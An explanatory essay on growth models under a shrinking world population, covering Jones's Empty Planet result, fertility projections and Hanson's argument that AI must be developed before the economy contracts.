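# Falling population, research effort and the cost of delaying AI

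## Ideas, researchers and the turn towards a shrinking population

Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain why average income rises over decades and centuries. Since about 1990, much of it has held that income per person keeps rising because people keep discovering new ideas, from vaccines to better ways of running a warehouse. In most of these models, the supply of ideas depends on how many people there are to look for them. That assumption raised few worries while the world's population grew. But women in most countries now have too few children to keep the population constant, and demographers expect the world total to peak and then fall, probably within this century. Economists have started to work out how a shrinking population would affect growth. Some writers conclude that if artificial intelligence (AI) can do research, it might replace the researchers that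 a shrinking population will lack, so the timing of its arrival may matter a good deal.

### Why ideas differ from other inputs

A million farmers can use the same fertiliser recipe without anyone having less of it, but two farmers cannot drive the same tractor at the same time. Economists call the recipe a nonrival good and the tractor a rival one. Paul Romer built this distinction into growth theory in 1990, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

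A country could double its output by building a second copy of every farm and factory and staffing them with a second set of workers. Both copies could use the same fertiliser recipe. Doubling only the rival inputs, here the farms, factories and workers, therefore doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to people and ideas together.

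The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, writes the relation in a form with people as the only rival input:

Y = A^σ × N

Y is output, N is the population, A is the stock of ideas ("knowledge"), and σ measures the effect of knowledge on output. Dividing Y by N gives income per person, A^σ, which does not contain N. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas because everybody can use all of them, whereas machines would have to be counted per head. A bigger population that finds more ideas therefore makes each of its members richer.

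Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually set σ to 1 and infer A from total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of labour and capital combined.

### Two classes of model

An idea production function is an equation for how fast new knowledge arrives, given the number of people looking and the knowledge they already hold. Jones's general version is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

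Here α is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort (the total input to finding ideas). If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Jones simplifies by letting everyone both produce goods and come up with ideas. Putting a fixed share of the population into research instead would only change the constant.

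The older models, by Romer, by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in effect set β to 0 and λ to 1. Knowledge then grows at a rate of α × N, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Economists call these models fully endogenous because they generate growth without any push from outside the model. But doubling N also doubles the growth rate, so if the population rises 1 percent a year, the growth rate of income doubles every seventy years. That is hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when the number of researchers multiplied but growth in the leading economies stayed roughly steady.

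Jones, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom responded in the 1990s with semi-endogenous models, in which β is greater than zero. Jones takes his values from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results in a range of fields. With λ at 1, they found β to be about 3, which means that each time knowledge doubles, it takes about eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

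Long-run growth in such a model follows in three steps. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so N^λ and A^β must grow at the same speed. If the population grows at rate n, then N^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal puts the growth rate of A at λn/β. Income per person is A^σ, so it grows σ times as fast:

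growth of income per person = (λσ/β) × n = γ × n

γ combines the three exponents into one number, the overall degree of increasing returns. With λ and σ at 1 and β at 3, γ is 1/3. Bloom and colleagues' other pair of estimates, λ at 3/4 and β at 2, gives 0.375, which Jones rounds to a third. If γ is a third and the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by a third of 1 percent a year and takes about two centuries to double.

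With γ = 1/3, a world with twice as many people eventually has incomes about 26 percent higher (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). A policy that permanently doubles the share of people doing research also raises long-run income by about 26 percent, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

A third of a percent is far below the growth rich countries have had. Population would have to grow 6 percent a year to produce 2 percent growth on its own. So in these models most of the growth of the recent past has to come from research effort rising faster than population, as countries put a larger share of their people into research. That share cannot go above 100 percent, and once it stops rising, the only growth left is γ × n.

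Jones points out that a constant population still finds new ideas, and living standards still rise without limit, though ever more slowly. With β = 3 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, income takes about 230 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again. If the population shrinks instead, Jones finds that knowledge and income per person level off while the number of people falls towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result.

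Ideas cross borders, so Jones argues that the relevant population for any one country is that of all the countries that create ideas, and that this may eventually be the whole world. On this view, population decline in Japan or Italy matters less than the global total.

### Fertility and replacement

The usual measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have if she lived her whole reproductive life under the birth rates of a single period. This estimate can differ from the number of children women have actually had by age 50. Nobody can know that number for today's young women for decades, so forecasters use the estimate.

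Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, is about 2.1 births per woman. It is above 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers, as Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* calculates the rate for Britain by dividing 2.06, the number of births for each girl born, by 0.98, a girl's chance of living to reproductive age, which gives 2.1. For the world, the same calculation is 2.08 divided by 0.94, or 2.21. The world figure is higher because more girls die young in poor countries and selective abortion has tilted the sex ratio in China and India.

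The difference between the familiar replacement threshold of 2.1 children per woman and the global one of 2.2 matters now because world fertility is passing through that range. Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s and about 2.25 in 2023, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*; more than two-thirds of humanity lives in countries below 2.1. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 2.2, down from 2.6 in 2007, which is slightly above the familiar threshold but no higher than the global one.

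Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, conclude that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, for the first time in its history. They base this on the higher replacement threshold, which they put near 2.20, and on their claim that the United Nations, whose figures nearly everyone uses, has been projecting too many births. The journalist Ben Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they checked 37 countries with recent data and found about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. This check is only suggestive, because those countries account for some 18 million projected births, a modest fraction of the world's, and it provides little evidence about sub-Saharan Africa, where records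 are poor. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson he was fairly sure the crossing came in 2023, but that better data might move it to 2022 or 2024. The UN's central projection puts the crossing about two decades away.

The location of the fall is more surprising than its date. The paper's abstract, given in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a statistical model of 236 countries since 1950 that splits each country's fertility into a trend shared by all countries and a trend of its own. The shared part peaked in 1978. The countries' own trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them point down, with none levelling off. Fertility is falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the people forecasters had counted on to hold up the average. Colombia's fertility rate is 1.06, Iran's 1.44 and Turkey's 1.48, according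 to figures that Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (2025) takes from a talk by Fernández-Villaverde. The United States' rate is about 1.57.

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, find that countries that moved late from high to low birth rates did so substantially faster than those that moved early. A forecaster who expected today's high-fertility countries to follow the old European timetable would put the decline too late.

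Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations for falling fertility fits the pattern. They conjecture that modern life itself makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. They also see nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman.

### Why the peak comes decades later

Humanity may already be below replacement fertility, but the population is still growing because of what demographers call momentum. Fernández-Villaverde illustrates this with a couple who have one child and four living parents. The couple is not replacing itself, but the child's birth increases the family from six people to seven. The family will shrink when the grandparents die.

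A hypothetical population shows the timing. Everyone lives exactly ninety years, so three generations are alive at once. At the start, each is larger than the one before it because of past growth. From year 0 on, each new generation is 5 percent smaller than its parents' generation.

| Year | Aged 60–90 | Aged 30–60 | Aged 0–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 240 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 95 | 275 |
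| 60 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 285 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 271 |

The number of young people falls from the start, yet the total rises by almost a fifth and peaks only after sixty years, because the large generations have to grow old first. Momentum also prolongs a decline. If parents in this example went back to exact replacement in year 90, the total would keep falling for another sixty years, to about 257, because small generations would still be replacing larger, older ones.

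Fernández-Villaverde says the number of children in the world has been falling since around 2012, and he expects the total population to start falling in about 2055. The earlier date may matter more for research. People born in 2012 will be 28 in 2040, and from around then each year's group of potential new researchers will be smaller than the last, well before the total population peaks.

### The peak and what follows it

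The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the standard reference, gives an 80 percent probability that the world's population will peak within this century, up from the UN's estimate of around 30 percent ten years earlier. Its medium variant shows the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Observers expected a new revision in July 2026, but in September 2026 the United Nations Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

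Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Fernández-Villaverde acknowledges that this is close to the UN's own low-fertility variant, so the disagreement is over which UN scenario is most likely. Projections that run past 2100 are rare. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, has extended to 2300 a set of scenarios that climate researchers use. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives the results.

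| Projection | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium variant | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion in 2100 |
| UN low variant, as Wood Mackenzie reports it | 8.9 billion, 2053 | 7.0 billion in 2100 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion, around 2056 | falls, slowly at first |
| IIASA, central scenario | around 2080 | about 4.2 billion in 2300 |
| IIASA, lowest scenarios | before 2100 | about 1 billion in 2300 |
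| IIASA, high-fertility scenario | most countries peak after 2100 | more than 15 billion in 2300 |

Recent birth data favour the lower projections, though not the lowest. China recorded 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, clearly below the 6.2 in the UN's medium variant but still somewhat closer to it than to the 4.7 in the low variant. Wood Mackenzie's analysts do not expect the UN's next revision to fall as far as the low variant. A peak in world population between the 2050s and the 2080s seems a reasonable estimate.

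The long run is much less certain. KC's highest scenario has 1.6 times as many people as his lowest in 2100 and 16 times as many in 2300, because small differences in fertility compound over generations. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.4 percent a year. The population does not settle at its peak in any of his lower scenarios. Once momentum had run out, fertility of 1.5 would shrink the population by roughly 1 percent a year, halving it every seventy years. Jones uses rates of decline of 0.5 and 1 percent in his examples, which are within the range that demographers think possible.

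Meanwhile, AI systems are doing a growing share of research work. In *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) calls the rise of smart machines just as the human population starts to fall an amazing coincidence. AI might do the research that the missing people would have done. If so, does a falling population raise the cost of delaying AI?

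## What growth models predict when the population shrinks

The cost of delaying AI depends partly on what growth would look like without it, and Jones provides a baseline. He reaches the Empty Planet result by keeping the equations for output and ideas from the two classes of growth model and replacing the growing population with one that shrinks at a constant rate. He then lets families choose how many children to have, and finds that a government can wait so long to raise the birth rate that raising it no longer seems worthwhile, even to someone who cares about future generations.

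### From falling numbers to a ceiling on income

The fully endogenous model, in which ideas never get harder to find, is the easier one to solve. Jones writes it as three equations:

Y = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

The last equation is the new one. In it, the population starts at N₀ and falls at a rate of η a year. If η is 1 percent, 100 people become 99 after one year, 61 after fifty and 37 after a hundred.

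Putting the third equation into the second gives a growth rate of g × e^(−ηt), where g is the growth rate when the decline begins. The growth rate falls by the same percentage each year as the population, so it approaches zero but always stays positive.

To find the level of knowledge, one adds up all this fading growth. The growth rate of A is the rate of change of its logarithm, so integrating from the start to year t gives

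log A_t = log A₀ + (g/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing, and the logarithm of knowledge approaches log A₀ + g/η. If g now stands for the initial growth rate of income per person, the final level of income y* relative to the starting level y₀ is

y*/y₀ = exp(g/η)

The semi-endogenous model takes one more step, because A appears on both sides of the idea production function:

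growth rate of A = α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt) ÷ A^β

Multiplying both sides by A^β moves all the knowledge to the left, where it becomes the rate of change of A^β/β. Integrating and dividing by the starting level gives

(A_t/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

with g as the initial growth rate of knowledge. Letting t run to infinity and converting knowledge into income, with γ = λσ/β, gives

y*/y₀ = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

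where g is again the initial growth rate of income. Both models therefore end in the Empty Planet result, with a finite ceiling on income per person.

A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year for ever puts in, over its entire future, only as many person-years as the initial population would put in over a century. If λ is 1, its income therefore approaches a ceiling equal to the income a constant population would reach after a hundred years. If λ is 3/4, the equivalent is about 133 years, because smaller groups of researchers duplicate less of each other's work. A constant population keeps adding person-years without limit, so its income has no ceiling.

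### How high the ceiling is and how soon growth fades

Suppose income is growing by 1 percent a year when the population starts to fall by 1 percent a year. In the fully endogenous model, g/η is 1, so income ends at e times its starting level, or about 2.7 times. In the semi-endogenous model with λ at 1 and β at 3, the bracket is 4 and its cube root is 1.6. With λ at 3/4 and β at 2, the bracket is 3.67 and its square root is 1.9. Jones therefore puts the total remaining gain at 60 to 90 percent of current income if ideas get harder to find, and at 170 percent if they don't.

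The ceiling depends on initial growth, g, and the rate of population decline, η, only through their ratio, so halving η has the same effect as doubling g. In Jones's 2020 working-paper version, growth starts at 2 percent instead of 1, and the ceilings are 7.4 times current income in the fully endogenous model and 1.9 times in the semi-endogenous one. The same ceilings appear on the right of this table, where initial growth is still 1 percent but the population declines half as fast.

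| Model | Ceiling, 1% decline | Half-life, 1% decline | Ceiling, 0.5% decline | Half-life, 0.5% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully endogenous | 2.7 | 97 years | 7.4 | 252 years |
| Semi-endogenous, λ = 1, β = 3 | 1.6 | 49 years | 1.9 | 86 years |
| Semi-endogenous, λ = 3/4, β = 2 | 1.9 | 73 years | 2.5 | 133 years |

The half-life is the time knowledge takes to cover half the distance to its final level. For a 1 percent population decline, the main text of the published article gives half-lives of 85 to 133 years in the semi-endogenous model and around 250 in the fully endogenous one. These figures are wrong. At that rate, the formula in Jones's appendix gives 49 to 73 years and 97 years. It reproduces the published figures, to within a year or two, only at a decline of 0.5 percent, the rate he uses later in the article when families choose their own fertility. The 1 percent ceilings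 are correct, but anyone who combines them with the published half-lives will think the slowdown takes nearly twice as long as it does, or more.

These formulas start from the day the population begins to fall, which for the world is probably still decades away. Growth may have slowed by then. If it has slowed to 0.5 percent and the population then falls by 1 percent a year, the semi-endogenous ceilings drop to between 1.4 and 1.5 times income at that date. If growth again starts at 1 percent but the population falls by only 0.4 percent a year, roughly the pace in IIASA's central scenario after 2100, the ceilings rise to between 2.0 and 2.8 times income at that date.

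### Shrinking, constant and growing populations compared

The difference between income that reaches a ceiling and income that grows without limit eventually becomes very large, but it takes a long time to show. The next table applies the semi-endogenous formula, with λ at 1, β at 3 and initial growth of 1 percent, to three populations that start at the same size. It shows income per person as a multiple of its starting level.

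| Years from the start | Population grows 1% a year | Population constant | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.62 | 2.52 | 1.58 |

After a century of population decline, people are about 10 percent poorer than they would have been with a constant population, and about 22 percent poorer than with a growing one. Most of the early slowdown in growth comes from ideas getting harder to find. Growth falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent within fifty years even if the population is constant, and to 0.28 percent if it shrinks. A later section examines whether ideas really get harder to find at this pace.

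If a population shrinks and then settles, its income has no ceiling, because person-years keep accumulating without limit. But growth can be very slow. If the population falls by 1 percent a year for 160 years, to a fifth of its initial size, and then stays there, income reaches about 1.5 times its starting level by the end of the decline and takes about another 3,900 years to double. Over centuries, the size at which a population settles therefore matters almost as much as whether it settles.

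Even the prediction of unlimited growth with a constant population depends on a modelling choice. Jones assumes that everyone comes up with ideas while they work, so research never stops altogether. In Romer's model, research is a separate job that people take up only if the market for their inventions is big enough to pay for it, so a constant population that is too small does no research. A shrinking population would at some point lose the incentive to do it.

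### What a child is worth to a family and to a planner

So far the population decline has been an assumption. To find out whether it could be a mistake that better policy would correct, Jones lets people choose how to divide one unit of time between working and raising children. The birth rate is proportional to the time spent on children, and people die at a constant rate. People care about how much they consume and how many descendants they have.

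Families weigh having a child against the earnings they would give up. They ignore the ideas the child may have, because their own share of the benefit from a nonrival idea is negligible. Economists call such an ignored effect an externality. Because of it, parents who choose sensibly for themselves can have too few children for society as a whole.

Jones compares their choice with that of a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets the birth rate and does count the ideas. What counts as best is itself unclear when policy affects how many people exist. Jones has the planner maximise the welfare of a family line, which depends on its members' consumption and on their number. In the version of the model that he works through in most detail, the value of the population, measured in years of average consumption, is

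for families: ε/ρ

for the planner: (ε + λz)/ρ

Here ε is the weight people put on having descendants and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future. The planner's extra term contains z, the value of the new ideas now arriving, also in years of consumption. Jones calls the extra worth that people have as finders of ideas the "idea value of people". In a steady state,

z = σg ÷ (ρ + βg)

where g is the growth rate of knowledge. With no growth, z is zero, and the planner values people exactly as families do.

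The reason is that z measures the value of the flow of new ideas. When a small population holds a huge stock of knowledge, one more person raises that stock by only a tiny percentage. The planner therefore has no reason to ask families for more children than they want, and if families want so few children that the population shrinks, the planner accepts that. So an economy that is already stagnating on an Empty Planet is also optimal by the planner's standards.

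But the planner's problem can have another solution, which Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos. If the population is growing, knowledge grows too, the idea value of people is positive, and the planner wants families large enough to keep the population growing.

Jones's numerical example sets λ to 3/4, β to 2 and life expectancy to 90 years. Families spend an eighth of their time on children, so the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. The population is worth about 23 years of average consumption to these families. It is worth about 38 years to the planner in the Expanding Cosmos, where population grows by 1.16 percent a year and income by 0.43 percent. The planner raises the time spent on children from 12.5 to 46 percent, which nearly quadruples the birth rate. Jones includes education in that time, but the increase is still far larger than a child allowance could plausibly achieve, so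 the example is more useful for showing that the two outcomes exist than for suggesting a policy.

### How a planner can start too late

Which of the two outcomes the planner chooses depends on when the planner takes over. Jones tracks the economy with a single number,

x = A^β ÷ N^λ

which he loosely calls knowledge per person. It is also one divided by the growth rate of knowledge: TFP grows by 1 percent a year when x is 100, and by 0.25 percent when x is 400. From the growth rates of A and N it follows that x changes each year by

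β − λ × n × x

where n is population growth. When the population shrinks, n is negative and x can only rise. To keep x from rising, the population has to grow by at least β/(λx) a year.

If the planner takes over while x is 100 or 400, people are valuable enough as a source of ideas that the planner chooses birth rates that lead to the Expanding Cosmos. This changes at an x of about 1,020, when TFP growth has slowed to 0.1 percent a year. The population would have to grow by 0.26 percent a year to keep x constant, and beyond this point the planner wants slower growth than that. So x rises, which slows the flow of ideas and lowers the value of having more people to find them, and the planner then wants even fewer children. From an x of around 1,600, the planner prefers a shrinking population. Income per person rises by only another 31 percent from there before it stops growing.

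Nothing physical prevents a late planner from reviving growth. If the population started and kept growing by 1 percent a year, income growth would eventually return to γ times 1 percent, as in any semi-endogenous model. The planner declines because parents would give up time now for small, distant benefits. The trap therefore comes from the planner's judgment of what is worthwhile, which depends on how heavily the planner discounts the future and how much weight the planner gives to the number of descendants.

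Discussing Jones's results at the June 2022 Hoover Institution conference on the paper, Samuel Kortum pointed out that, for the right value of x, the planner is indifferent between a future in which people and ideas multiply for ever and one in which both run down. He suggested that anyone who finds the second future clearly worse should either change the planner's preferences or reconsider their dislike of slow growth. He also noted that the case for subsidising births is weak when technological change is already slow, which is how a finance minister would encounter the trap.

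The threshold is also a long way off. With Jones's parameters, an economy that starts at 1 percent TFP growth and whose population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year takes about 240 years to reach an x of 1,020. By then the population has fallen by 70 percent and income per person has doubled. If a government delayed acting for fifty years, the economy would still be well within the range where the planner chooses growth.

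The harmful delay in this model is a delay in raising the birth rate. The article's abstract warns of a trap "if there are delays in implementing optimal policy", and Jones means fertility policy. AI does not appear in his equations. Applying the trap to a delay in AI would require a separate argument that AI built late would be worth less, as children born late are worth less to this planner. Nothing in the model supports that, because the planner's choice depends on the resources needed to raise children.

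The trap also depends on how much ideas matter. If ideas get harder to find at a fast enough rate, which lowers γ, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the planner chooses a shrinking population, however early the planner takes over. The same happens at Jones's baseline γ of 0.375 if the satisfaction people get from extra consumption falls somewhat faster than he assumes. In his example, raising γ to 1 brings the Expanding Cosmos back. The ceiling on income in a shrinking population doesn't depend on these assumptions about preferences, so it is the more robust of his two findings.

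### Better-educated people instead of more people

If research depends on the skills of researchers as well as their number, a smaller but better-educated population might find as many ideas. Economists call skills, knowledge and health embodied in people human capital. Jones answers the objection in a footnote. Let h be human capital per person, so that the input to finding ideas is h × N, and suppose that h grows with the time people spend learning:

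change in h = α × (time spent learning) × h^ψ − δh

The exponent ψ measures how much existing human capital helps people gain more, and δ is the rate at which human capital decays. If ψ is below 1, human capital h levels off, and the decline in population N eventually outweighs the gains in h. If ψ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Human capital grows at a steady exponential rate that could offset the loss of people only if ψ is exactly 1.

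Jones calls ψ = 1 a knife-edge case and thinks it is the wrong one. Children are born knowing nothing, however much their grandparents learned. For ψ to equal 1, sixteen years of schooling would have to make each generation more capable than the last, and studies of individual earnings have found no such rise in the returns to education. He finds it more natural to assume that sixteen years of schooling brings each generation up to the same high level.

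Several economists have nonetheless tried to rescue growth this way. Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, add human capital to models of research with a declining population, along with a class-size effect in which each child may learn more when there are fewer children. Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2025), in *Human capital-based growth with depopulation and class-size effects*, find that slower population growth can lower or raise long-run income growth, depending on whether the class-size effect exceeds a critical strength. Their model builds on Robert Lucas's 1988 model, which Jones identifies with ψ equal to 1. Whether human capital can rescue growth therefore depends heavily on whether one accepts the knife-edge assumption that ψ equals 1.

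Evidence suggests that families substitute education for children only modestly. Klaus Prettner and colleagues compared countries and found that a 1 percent fall in fertility goes with a 0.124 percent rise in average human capital, according to WU Vienna, Prettner's university. On that estimate, a fall in fertility from 2.1 to 1.5 children per woman would go with average human capital about 4 percent higher, while the population would shrink by more than a quarter each generation. Prettner concludes that education and health can only partly make up for falling birth rates.

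One-off gains of this kind can still delay the slowdown. Kortum pointed out in his discussion of Jones's paper that the world makes little use of the ingenuity of the people it already has, and that using more of it would push the problem further into the future. Jones's simple model leaves out rising education and better use of talent, although he counts them among the important sources of the past century's growth. Urbanisation could also postpone the slowdown, even while the total population falls, if people in cities have more ideas. All of these gains raise the ceiling and delay the approach to it, but they don't remove it, because a population can only become fully educated or fully urban once.

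### More machines and land for each person

When a population falls, its houses, roads and machines remain, so capital per person rises. Sasaki and Hoshida (2017), in *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, found that this could keep income per person growing at a positive rate forever, even as technological progress dies away. In their semi-endogenous growth model, workers choose between research and producing goods. As the population falls, they leave research, and the share of workers doing it reaches zero within a finite time.

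Jones traces the growth to the assumption that capital never wears out. If capital instead wears out at a rate δ, and investment is negligible compared with the existing stock, the stock shrinks at δ while the population shrinks at η, so capital per person grows at η − δ. That is positive only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. Populations decline by perhaps 1 percent a year or less, while capital depreciates by 3 to 5 percent or more. At realistic rates, capital per person therefore settles at a constant level.

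Income per person settles at a higher level in a shrinking population than in a constant one, because less investment goes into equipping newcomers. In a textbook model with depreciation at 5 percent and a third of income going to capital, moving from a constant population to one that shrinks by 1 percent a year gives a one-time rise in income per person of about 12 percent. This roughly offsets the 10 percent loss from a century of slower discovery in the earlier comparison. For the first century or so, the material effects of population decline on the average person might nearly cancel out, leaving aside the cost of supporting more old people.

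Land and minerals do not wear out, so the amount per person rises as the population shrinks. Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe on an Earth full of land and natural resources would have an extremely high income. If resources cannot easily replace labour, each extra unit per person adds less, and even an infinite amount produces a finite income. Sasaki reached the same conclusion for capital in later work, where long-run growth comes only from technological progress if capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other. Substitution also matters for AI, because a machine that can do everything a worker can do is, in effect, capital that substitutes perfectly for labour.

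### Losing knowledge as well as people

Jones's ceiling is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that humanity keeps everything it has learned. Some civilisations lost fundamental techniques as they declined, and Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's work on two islands. Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, and the small population of Flinders Island died out several thousand years after settling there. Kremer doubted that we can infer much about the whole world from such cases.

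Jones notes that if knowledge decays at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population eventually fall instead of levelling off. In the semi-endogenous model, they can fall only so fast. As knowledge disappears, ideas become easier to find again, and the remaining people can replace enough of what is lost to hold the decline at a steady rate. With γ at a third and the population shrinking by 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually fall by about a third of 1 percent a year, halving roughly every two centuries. If knowledge decays more slowly than that, income falls at the rate of decay.

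A recent model that includes capital and research spending gives a similar answer. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, assume that part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete every period. They point out that income per person can still rise as the population declines if research is productive enough, but their conditions for this are hard to meet. If doubling capital and labour doubles output, as the replication argument behind nonrival ideas implies, income per person can rise while the population shrinks only at parameter values for which they prove the economy's steady growth path is unstable. In the conventional parameter range, knowledge shrinks along with the population.

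Jones leaves the decay of knowledge out of his main model, partly because living standards keep rising in it, and a society that is getting richer may well keep its means of storing knowledge. That seems reasonable for the first few centuries. It is less certain for a population of a few million, which is what ten billion people would become after about eight hundred years of decline at 1 percent a year.

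### What could overturn the result

Jones says that his results are not a forecast. In his slides for the 2022 conference, he describes them as a study of one force among several and names some others that could outweigh it.

Medical advances could end the population decline. In Jones's calibration, births add about 0.6 percent to the population each year and deaths remove 1.1 percent, so if discoveries brought mortality to zero, the population would grow even at today's low birth rates. Evolution could also end the decline, because groups that have many children, for genetic or cultural reasons, make up a growing share of each generation. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups kept their birth rates, the world's population would eventually start growing again, but nobody knows whether they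 would. Some demographers have also suggested that fertility might recover as the status of women improves, and a return to replacement fertility would remove the ceiling.

If automation and AI added to research effort, living standards might keep rising even as the population slowly shrank. Jones mentions this possibility in one sentence of his conclusion but does not model it there. He also raises it as a question on his last slide: "Can AI produce ideas, so people are not necessary?"

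## The argument that AI must be built before the population falls too far

Jones left open whether AI could produce ideas in place of people. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks it could if people build it in time. He expects innovation to all but stop once the world economy starts to shrink, so he thinks AI that matches human abilities must be invented before then. Deliberately slowing AI development makes that harder. Several other writers object to a long pause on related grounds, though most give population a smaller role.

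### Why Hanson expects innovation to stop

Hanson explains his reasoning in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. People try the easiest and most profitable innovations first, which slows progress over time, but a richer and better-equipped world can pursue more ideas, which speeds it up. Apart from a few rare jumps, growth has been roughly exponential, so Hanson infers that the two effects about cancel out. If the world economy shrinks to half its peak size, he expects innovation to run at no more than half its peak rate.

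One reader objected that this shows innovation slowing, not stopping. Hanson replies by assuming that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity. In an economy that doubles every 24 years, the latest year always accounts for about 3 percent of all activity to date, so each year adds about the same percentage to what people know. In a shrinking economy, the latest year is an ever smaller part of the total, and the percentage gain falls towards zero. The reader is right that people still find something every year, but the total they will ever find is finite, as in the Empty Planet result.

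Hanson cites Jones's model in support and adds capital to it. If investors keep adding or removing capital so that its return stays constant, a shrinking labour force still brings innovation to a halt. This result depends on labour being essential to the economy. Labour would no longer be essential if AI could do everything a researcher does, so Hanson can consistently hold that population decline ends innovation and that AI could prevent innovation from ending.

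He also expects a shrinking economy to lose efficiency in other ways. Many modern production methods have high fixed costs and are worthwhile only at large scale, so a smaller world would abandon some of them. It would repair ageing complex systems that a growing economy would replace, and its workforce would be older. Hanson grants that people would inherit more capital and face less congestion, but he doesn't expect new technology once the decline is under way. Innovation would restart only when the economy had regained its old size, plausibly many centuries later.

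### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how long people have by assuming that the world economy grows at its past rate until it suddenly starts shrinking for ever. He asks how many extra years of ordinary growth would produce as much as the whole infinite decline.

Let the economy produce 1 unit a year at the moment of the switch. If it had kept growing, doubling every D years, its total output over the next T years would have been

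(D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

If it shrinks instead, halving every H years, its total output over all future time is

H ÷ ln 2

Setting the two equal and solving for T gives Hanson's formula:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The ratio H/D is the economy's total output after the switch divided by its total output before it. If D is 20 years and H is 60, the future total is three times the past total, so cumulative output ends at four times its level at the switch. That is two doublings, which take 40 years in a growing economy.

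Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time since 1980, and puts the switch 30 years ahead. He assumes 30-year generations and uses the population's halving time as a stand-in for the economy's.

| Halving time (H) | Fertility Hanson matches to it | Innovation after the peak | Total including the 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
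| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 120 years | 1.68 | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

The fertility figure of 1.68 is slightly off. It gives a halving time of 120 years only if the replacement rate is 2.0, but Hanson uses 2.1 for the figures of 1.05 and 1.48. With a replacement rate of 2.1, fertility of 1.68 halves the population in about 93 years and leaves about 85 years' worth of innovation.

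A "year's worth" is the innovation that a year of ordinary growth would have brought, so the results aren't calendar dates, even though Hanson gives 73 years as about 2097. After the peak, each year's worth takes more than a calendar year. The next table applies his assumptions to an economy that halves every 60 years and shows how long people would take to develop a technology that needs a given amount of further innovation.

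| Innovation the technology needs | Calendar years until it arrives |
|---|---|
| 30 years' worth | 30 |
| 40 years' worth | 42 |
| 50 years' worth | 63 |
| 60 years' worth | 100 |
| 70 years' worth | 208 |
| 75 years' worth | never |

Hanson says his estimate errs on the high side, because in reality growth would slow before it reversed. But some of his other choices make the estimate too low. Total output can keep rising after the population peaks, as long as income per person grows faster than the population shrinks. In Jones's semi-endogenous examples, where income per person starts out growing 1 percent a year and the population falls 0.5 percent a year, total output would keep rising for another 27 to 39 years.

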